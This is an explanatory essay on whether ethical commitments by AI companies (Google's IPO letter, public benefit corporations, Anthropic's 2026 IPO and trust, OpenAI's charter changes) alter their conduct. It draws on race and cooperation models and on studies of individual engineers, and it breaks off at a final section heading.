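# Do ethical commitments in AI companies' business plans change what developers do?

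## What does it mean to build ethics into an AI company's business plan?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often make commitments, which are public statements that they will or will not do certain things on safety or ethical grounds. Some commitments appear only on a web page, while others are in documents that shape how the company makes money, such as the prospectus it gives investors, the certificate of incorporation that legally creates it, or the internal policy that determines when a product can be released.

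Much of the older writing on AI ethics dealt with the software and not the business. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) reviewed 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. The guidelines concentrated on automated decisions, meaning the data that go into a system and how the model works, and tended to neglect investment, hiring, marketing and sales. This neglect matters because a company whose model passes every fairness test may still sell it to anyone for any purpose. The review also warned of "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its principles to get ahead of competitors.

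### What companies promise

Some commitments limit what a company will sell. In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, written for Google's initial public offering (IPO) of shares in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that the company took no payment for its search results or for including a site in them. It sold advertisements beside the results and labelled them as advertisements. The promise ruled out selling places in the results, which plenty of customers would have bought.

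Other commitments concern what a company does before it releases a model. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test new models for dangerous behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a practice known as red-teaming. In a stricter version, a company commits in advance to apply stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2024) calls these promises "if-then commitments". They appear in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which dangers they test for and what they do if they find them.

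A company can also make promises about who controls it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust elects a majority of the board. The idea is that people who gain nothing from a release should choose the directors who oversee it. But the seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

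Some of these promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but testing happens inside the company, and the public mostly learns about it from the company itself. A promise about control changes who makes decisions without forbidding anything, so it matters only if those people decide differently from the ones they replaced.

### Slogans, policies and legal duties

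The same promise can be weak or strong depending on its form. A value statement names an aim. "Don't be evil", the best-known line in Google's letter, is a value statement, and it is hard to break because it doesn't specify what would count as a violation. A policy is a rule detailed enough that an outsider could catch the company violating it. Google had a policy too. Page and Brin wrote that they would live up to the slogan by keeping users' trust and refusing payment for search results. But a company can usually rewrite its own policies.

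A legal duty is harder to drop because someone else can enforce it or must agree before it changes. Any such commitment is binding. The legal duty AI companies mention most comes from being a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its founding certificate and against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, under which Anthropic is incorporated, provides this definition.

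Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest as well. But they have no duty to put safety first, and the statute leaves them a lot of room in how they balance these interests.

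The word "developer" has two meanings that are often confused in this debate. In law and policy, it means a company that builds an AI system, and a "frontier developer" is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. In ordinary speech, it means a person who writes software. A company can change what it does without its engineers changing how they work, as when a board delays a release. An engineer may also object to something the company considers consistent with its principles. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a company its founders set up for the sake of safety, and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). From here on, "developer" alone means the company, and "individual developer" means an engineer or researcher.

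### From "Don't be evil" to the stock market

Google's 2004 letter already contained most of the later ideas. Page and Brin argued that a company that does good will serve its shareholders better in the long run, even if it gives up some short-term gains. To give themselves the power to act on this, they asked investors to accept a structure in which the founders' shares carried ten votes each and the shares on sale carried one. They said this would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. New shareholders would share in the profits but have very little say. The structure protected the founders from outside pressure to drop the slogan, but it also left nobody outside the company able to hold them to it. Critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

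Delaware's law on public benefit corporations took effect in August 2013, according to H2O's online casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. The law allowed a company to write a public purpose into its certificate of incorporation and require its directors to weigh that purpose.

OpenAI took another route. It began as a nonprofit, and in April 2018 it published a Charter. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because it feared a race that left no time for precautions, OpenAI promised, unusually for a company, to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also declared in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty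 is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but OpenAI named nobody in the Charter who could sue on humanity's behalf.

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI and wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its certificates of incorporation. In 2021 the stated purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

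On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Other public benefit corporations had already traded publicly, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, but all were far smaller.

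At the opening bell, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. Mowshowitz had found a weaker commitment in the October prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, though it will let in independent evaluators even if other companies don't. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain after the company missed a revenue target.

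### What would the company have done otherwise?

A commitment changes a company's behaviour only if the company acts differently from how it would have acted without the commitment. Checking whether the company kept its promise is therefore the wrong test, or at least an incomplete one. Suppose a company promises to test a model for six months but tests it for only three. If it would otherwise have tested for one month, the promise still added two months of testing. If a second company promises and completes one month of testing that it would have done anyway, it has kept its promise without changing its behaviour.

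Nobody can observe how a company would have acted if it had made no promise. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that with AI now speeding up the work, Anthropic could drive at 200 miles per hour but was choosing to pace itself at something like 90. The independent evaluator METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding doesn't disprove Amodei's claim of restraint, because a company with no scruples might have sped up still more. But outsiders cannot confirm how fast Anthropic could have gone.

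Researchers can only make indirect comparisons. They can compare a company before and after it made the promise, or compare companies that made the promise with companies that did not. Both comparisons can mislead in three ways.

A company's ethical commitment may describe what it would do anyway. Political scientists ran into this problem with treaties. Countries mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that these treaties often require little more than the countries would have done without them. High compliance may therefore only mean that the promises were easy to keep, so it doesn't support some scholars' inference that enforcement hardly matters.

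Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five principles in April 2026, including universal prosperity. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) cites that principle as the reason OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power and builds data centres around the world. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the principles also serve as a rationale for OpenAI's business moves. Altman may well be sincere, but a company that simply wanted to sell as much AI as possible would also build data centres, so building them isn't evidence that the principle changed what OpenAI does.

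Companies that make ethical commitments may already be more careful than others, which makes it hard to tell whether the commitments change what they do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators and found that those who signed earlier tended to score higher. Signing may have made them more careful, or they may have signed early because they were already doing most of what the White House asked. The scores may also differ because early signers had more time, and because the researchers counted only what companies had published, which favours firms with the staff to write things up. Apple, which scored lowest at 13%, signed in July 2024, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence that December. They recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment,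 partly to show whether they had changed course.

Finally, the company may rewrite the promise before it constrains what the company does. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to state its mission in its tax filings, and Fortune (2026) traced the wording year by year. The earliest version included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison compared the same filings and found that OpenAI removed this sentence in 2018 and cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in 2020.

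Replacing a promise can attract less notice than deleting it. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it does not appear among Altman's five principles. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, but when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, it named the five principles as the guide to its work. A reader of both documents can't tell whether the old promise is still in force. Altman wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions and would be open about when and why its principles change. There are honest reasons to revise a promise, since a rule from 2018 may not suit the technology of 2026. But a company that can revise its promises at will can avoid breaking one by dropping it first.

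### Why costly actions are the best evidence

For these reasons, promises that are easy to keep are nearly useless as evidence. Costly actions are better evidence. These are steps that a company takes to honour a commitment even though they lose it money, data, customers or time.

The idea owes something to the study of international relations, where governments have long had to guess whether a rival means what it says. In October 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied that work to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down, and it described four ways to create one:

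- A company ties its hands when it makes a promise in public, so that breaking it brings embarrassment.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for instance by building facilities to test models.
- It takes on instalment costs when it agrees to keep paying later, as with continuing outside verification.
- It accepts reducible costs when it spends first and may earn the money back, as with research into models that people can interpret more easily.

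Most commitments by AI companies carry a penalty only if the company breaks its word and somebody notices and minds. A commitment is more informative when the company loses money by keeping it. A business that cared only about profit would not normally turn away a customer or withhold a finished product, so when a company does either, there is much less reason to suspect that it would have done the same anyway. The sums can be large. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was over rules of use, such as whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk.

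Even so, a sacrifice does not prove that an ethical commitment changed what a company did. The sacrifice may be an investment, since a company that gives up one contract may win several others from customers who admire the decision. A delay that looks principled may have an ordinary cause, such as a shortage of computing power. And a company whose leaders care about safety might have made the same sacrifice without a written promise, in which case the leaders are responsible for the behaviour, and it may end when they leave. The evidence is most convincing when a company made a specific promise well before keeping it required a sacrifice, then kept it when it could have quietly amended the text.

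The absence of costly actions is also ambiguous. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that careful AI development is a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices. A company in that position might sincerely hold its principles and still not act on them, because it would lose customers to a competitor without such principles. How often companies are in that position depends on how much safety costs them and whether anyone will pay for it.

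## Can safety pay for itself?

If safety made money, a company would need no commitment to it, because the pursuit of profit would lead to the same choices. Many people in the industry expect safety to make money to some extent, because they think careful companies will win customers and staff, suffer fewer disasters and get on better with governments. Where they are right, a commitment adds little, though it may help managers keep next year's profits in mind when they are tempted by this quarter's sales. A commitment can do much more where safety costs more than it earns.

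### Who might pay for safety

An AI company can recover part of its spending on safety through sales, because some of the research that makes models safer also makes them better at what customers pay for. A business that lets a language model handle its payroll, for example, wants the model to follow instructions, keep information confidential and avoid deleting data by mistake.

Anthropic's pitch to investors relies on that overlap. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as part of its commitment to safety and responsibility. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, noted that the filing also includes case-study graphics for customers such as Walmart, the drug maker Lilly, PayPal and the trading firm Jane Street. An erratic model could cost any of them a lot of money. Mowshowitz thinks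 Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. It mostly treats alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend, as an ordinary engineering matter. That is a sensible way to talk to a bank, which has good reason to care whether a model leaks its data but much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

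Reliability benefits the buyer, while the safety that most AI companies commit to largely benefits people who have no part in the sale. Evidence that buyers pay for safety itself would have to show customers paying more, or accepting a worse product, for a protection that helped only outsiders. Such evidence is scarce, and Anthropic's sales don't provide it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to the products: people disliked several of the Claude Opus models, Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers had been paying chiefly for safety, a rival's better model should have mattered less. This is one commentator's account of one quarter, and a seasonal dip may have contributed, but it is consistent with a market in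 which people buy the model that works best.

Buyers may also treat safety as a sign of reliability. They can't inspect a model's training, so a published safety policy may reassure them that the company is careful in general. That gives the company more reason to do safety work that buyers can see, such as publishing test results, than work they can't see.

Recruitment is a second possible source of profit. A researcher who could work anywhere may choose an employer with a purpose they share, perhaps for less money. But if that purpose is making AI safe, many of the company's staff will be people who worry about AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a colleague publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Staff like these can make it harder for a company to drop its principles,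 since they may leave. They can also embarrass a company that has kept its promises, if they come to think its whole line of business is too dangerous.

Safer companies should also have fewer accidents, and so pay less in damages and lose fewer customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that every harm in the filing's risk section appears as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compares the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register records who was harmed, including people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm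 wrongly flagged. Anthropic did nothing improper in leaving such people out, since a prospectus exists to inform shareholders. But the company also saves nothing by preventing harms that fall only on other people.

A company with a reputation for caution might also hope for goodwill from governments, such as lighter supervision or a hand in writing the rules. Anthropic's experience in 2026 has been the opposite. In its prospectus, it warns investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It says the government might investigate the company, enforce rules against it but not against its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and granting visas to its staff. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over what they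 leave out, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it does have some basis. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and facing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and in September President Trump mocked Dario Amodei as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out about AI policy, and whether that earns goodwill seems to depend on who is in office.

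The last argument, which people at Anthropic and elsewhere call the "race to the top", is that when customers or recruits reward one company for adopting a safer practice, competitors copy it so as not to lose out. The blog post *Two Anthropics* sums this up as a shift by the whole industry. Such a shift could do a great deal of good, but the first company loses its advantage once competitors catch up, which complicates the argument about profit. The process also works only for practices that outsiders can see and want.

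### A company with nothing to sell

Another way to protect safety from the market is to stay out of it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They intended to make one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. They claim on the company's home page, *Superintelligence is within reach*, that their business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They also plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided safety stays ahead. Hetzner (2024), covering the launch for Fortune, couldn't see from the founders' statement how they would cover their costs or earn their investors a return.

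So far, investors have funded SSI. It has raised more than $7 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and give it access to new chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Verdict, a business news site, cited a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth $5 billion.

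By late August, SSI seemed less insulated from commercial pressure. Some of its investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of them, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, said that SSI meant to launch its first language model within days. That would be hard to reconcile with SSI's plan to make superintelligence its only product. Globes also thought that Nvidia, a major investor, would probably recoup its money by selling chips to SSI, which gives Nvidia an interest in SSI growing quickly.

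SSI's business model let it go two years without selling anything, which a company that depended on customers could hardly have done. It is unclear whether that freedom made its work safer. SSI keeps its research secret, and it may have released nothing because it had nothing ready. Its investors will presumably want a return eventually. If SSI held to its original plan, the pressure to sell would come all at once, when it released a superintelligence and a mistake could do the most damage.

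### Where the commercial case runs out

An invented example shows how profit and safety can conflict. Suppose a company has a new model ready for sale and could delay it for further testing. The delay would cost the company $2 billion and cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. An incident would do $200 billion of harm. The company would bear $20 billion of that through damages, lost customers and repairs, and other people would bear the rest.

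The delay lowers the chance of an incident by two percentage points. That is worth 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion, to the company, and 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, to society as a whole, including the company. After subtracting the delay's $2 billion cost, society gains $2 billion if the company waits, but the company loses $1.6 billion. A profit-seeking company therefore releases the model, even if its managers understand the risk perfectly.

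A commitment to test for longer changes this decision only if breaking it would cost the company at least another $1.6 billion. That loss could come from departing customers, staff resignations or a court penalty. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone would notice the broken commitment, the loss on discovery must be at least $3.2 billion. The company would choose to test for longer even without a commitment if it stood to lose $100 billion in an incident, half of the total harm.

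By the same arithmetic, a commitment improves matters only when the delay costs between $0.4 billion and $4 billion. If the delay cost less, the company would wait anyway, and if it cost more, an immediate release would be better even for society. Real companies know these figures far less precisely, and the people who estimate the risk often work for the company that wants to sell the model.

A company bears only a tiny share of the harm from a very large disaster, because its shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. A disaster that did damage worth ten times the company's value would cost them no more than one that just wiped out the company. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue the company. It would also kill the shareholders, so they have a strong reason to care about the risk, but that reason isn't reflected in the company's accounts.

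### What a delay could cost Anthropic

The $2 billion in the example is made up, and a real delay could cost much more. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to both Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is about twelve years of revenue at the pace of its third-quarter sales. Anthropic can pay those bills comfortably only if it keeps growing fast, and its growth depends on new models.

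Some of Anthropic's computing suppliers also finance it. Rijo found in the contracts attached to the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to what it owes instead of paying in cash. Interest on the full amount would be nearly $4 billion in the first year, whether or not Anthropic had a new model to sell.

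This gives some weight to Sharma's question about whether Anthropic's authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, because a delay that caused Anthropic to miss one of Google's targets might postpone funding as well as sales. But late funding isn't the same as lost profit, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It could afford the hypothetical $2 billion delay many times over. The computing contracts make a long slowdown expensive, but they wouldn't force Anthropic to release a particular model in a particular month.

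Anthropic may worry more about its rivals than its creditors. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using each generation of AI to help build a better one. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. On that view, a company that pauses could fall behind permanently.

### How a race wears safety down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a mathematical model of this fear in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI.

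Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

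A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity: the team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then face the same choice and settle on the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε:

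- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep lowering their safety, s, as long as the gain exceeds the loss. If μ is at least en, they never start. Otherwise they stop at s = μ/(en), where the gain equals the loss, and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). More enmity (e) raises that chance because losing hurts more. More teams (n) raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to what happens if it wins carelessly.

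Armstrong and colleagues worked out two other cases. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, since they have the most ground to make up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

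| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have no particular reason to think that cutting a few corners will put them ahead. Adding competitors doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters enough in deciding who wins, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

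In the invented example, the company released its model because other people would bear most of the harm. In the race, a team would lose everything it could have won if it caused a disaster, but it still cuts its precautions because it also fears losing the race. Making companies pay for the harm they do would solve the problem in the example but not, by itself, the problem in the race.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that binds itself to full safety, but the effect can be calculated from their assumptions. Take two teams with enmity and μ both at 1 and nobody's capability known, where the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team visibly commits to full safety (s = 1) and can't back out, its rival no longer has to cut corners to keep up. The rival's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The committed team now wins only a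 third of the time, but it is still better off because its wins are always safe.

With five teams, the committed team almost never wins, the other four go on racing each other, and the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same point about real companies when explaining a change to Anthropic's safety policy in 2026. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that he told Time unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies are all building advanced models, so the industry looks more like the five-team race than the two-team one.

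But Armstrong and colleagues present this as a simple model, and it leaves a good deal out. It has one race, one winner and no second chance, while actual companies release AI models every few months and several make money at the same time. It also has no customers, courts or regulators, and the teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

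### When rivals can afford to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, took up the question of agreement. They accept that competition can push companies to develop AI less carefully than the companies themselves would like. They deny that this has to happen, since many companies would prefer a world in which everyone was careful, and they name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

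- high trust, meaning each company is confident that the others will cooperate;
- shared upside, meaning all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful;
- low exposure, meaning a company loses little if it is careful and the others are not;
- low advantage, meaning a company gains little by being careless while the others are careful;
- shared downside, meaning all of them do badly if everyone is careless.

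An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 12. Each company then does better by being careless, even if it trusts the other to be careful. Now suppose customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available, so the 12 falls to 8. Being careful gains a company 2 if its rival is careful and loses it 4 if not, so it is worth doing if the chance of a careful rival is above two thirds. If the lone careful company gets 2 instead of 0, perhaps because it keeps some loyal customers, the chance only has to exceed one half. If shared carelessness also has a worse outcome, lowering the 4 to 3, the chance only has to exceed one third.

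The commercial advantages of safety don't have to cover its whole cost. Advantages too small to make a company careful on its own can still be enough when it expects its rivals to be careful too. A company's commitment can create that expectation among its rivals, but only if they believe it, which is harder when the company can rewrite it at will.

Askell and colleagues also think that companies sometimes misjudge their situation. Some ignore safety risks, care too much about beating others and too little about how well everyone does, or overestimate how much their interests conflict. The authors recommend correcting such mistakes in public, so that each company knows the others understand the stakes too. They consider this especially important between countries, where differences in language and culture make misunderstanding more likely. But if companies are right that the winner will take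 nearly everything, better information won't make them cooperate.

This advice need not contradict the finding that ignorance makes a race safer, because the two works concern different kinds of information. In the race, information about how capable each team is can be dangerous because a team can use it to judge whether cutting corners could win. Cooperation depends on knowing how careful the others are. But the same inspection may reveal both, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust.

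The same logic fits the two promises Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. Anthropic risks little by admitting independent evaluators, even if its rivals refuse to, and doing so gives those rivals some reason to trust it. Slowing down could lose the company customers and perhaps its competitive position, which would explain why its promise to slow down depends on the rest of the industry.

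## Does a written code change what individual developers do?

Engineers and product managers make many of the decisions that determine whether a principle adopted by a company's board changes its products. They choose what data an app collects, which faults to fix before a release and whether to tell anyone about a problem.

Researchers can test the effect of a written code more directly on individual developers than on whole companies. They can't require randomly chosen AI companies to sign a charter, but they can easily show a code of ethics to half of a group of programmers and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

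### An experiment with 168 programmers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran such an experiment in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as its lead programmer. Seventy-eight, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, adapted from programmers' forum posts and an earlier study of business students. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or answered that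 they were unsure.

One scenario resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, took code home shortly before leaving for its competitor Uber. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of each group would stay late (41 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 47 of the 56 who had not).

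Opinion was more divided on a scenario like the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software that cheated the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Those who had seen the code were slightly more willing to cheat, but the difference is too small to mean anything. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals.

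These results make a large effect unlikely, but the code may still have had a modest one. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the study would usually have missed the effect of a code that changed one answer in ten. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code gave the same answer, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. That difference would be statistically significant on its own, but a study with so many comparisons will often produce one that large by chance, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for this.

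The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with something closer to a slogan. The results suggest that the detail added little, but they can't show whether the slogan itself made both groups more careful.

The setting was also unlike a real job. Participants read a professional body's code once and then said what they would do, with no manager hurrying them and no employer to reward or punish them. A company that trains its staff in its own code and dismisses people who violate it might get better results, but people under a real deadline may behave worse than they say they would. McNamara and colleagues also review earlier experiments in other fields. Several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

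The students' knowledge of the news seemed to matter more than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding engineers of such scandals might work better than giving them a code. But the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The students who mentioned the scandal may also have recognised which answer looked bad.

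A code may also address people who can't make the decision it concerns. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes are poor guides for engineers, who would do better to discuss ethics as part of building a product. In its example, a team is asked to keep birds off a property. The engineers can weigh the ethics of different methods, but someone above them has already decided to keep the birds away.

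### What engineers do when they object

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked 115 software engineers about times when a system they had to work on troubled them, and interviewed 21 of them at length. The participants were volunteers, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, and only one interviewee was working for a big technology company. But it describes in detail what happens after an engineer notices a problem.

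The outcome depended largely on how much of the business the concern threatened. An engineer who reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes set off a big investigation, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Another worked on insurance software that rounded the location of each property, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He proposed that the software flag borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to raise his concern, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

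Some engineers got projects changed by raising practical objections instead of ethical ones. One researcher feared that software for identifying people from their faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they agreed to an easier project that only checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Other engineers deliberately did poor work, asked for a different project or resigned. A resignation occasionally ended a project that depended on one person, but sometimes the company hired a replacement.

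Written principles came up in two of the accounts. One interviewee quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers, urging them to spend more on vetting employers for a job-matching app or slow the project down. The same person recalled that a director warned them, after an ethical complaint, that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". At another company, a policy allowed anyone to stay off software projects for military use. Unlike the interviewee who quoted the code, engineers there did not have to persuade anyone, but the company could still do the military work with other staff.

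### When a launch is near

Larger companies often employ specialists in "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on issues such as fairness, privacy and safety. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements.

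The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but met resistance when their advice would delay a product. Senior leaders set launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and employees' promotions depended on meeting deadlines and targets. The ethics staff usually had no authority to order a change. A former ethics worker recalled that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams also tended to consult them late, often after training a model, when any serious change had to be rushed. Some product teams may never have consulted them. Of six product managers who answered a separate inquiry from Ali and colleagues, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

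One intern's job was to prove that a platform would lose more money by ignoring harm than by growing more slowly to prevent it. He never saw evidence strong enough to convince the company. When the harm falls on people outside the company, such evidence may not exist.

Staff who press ethical concerns take a personal risk. One ethics specialist told Ali and colleagues that he had left his company because he expected that he would have to tell teams to cancel launches and would have no protection if they turned on him. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Google fired her in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models.

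### More official roles, but how much more power?

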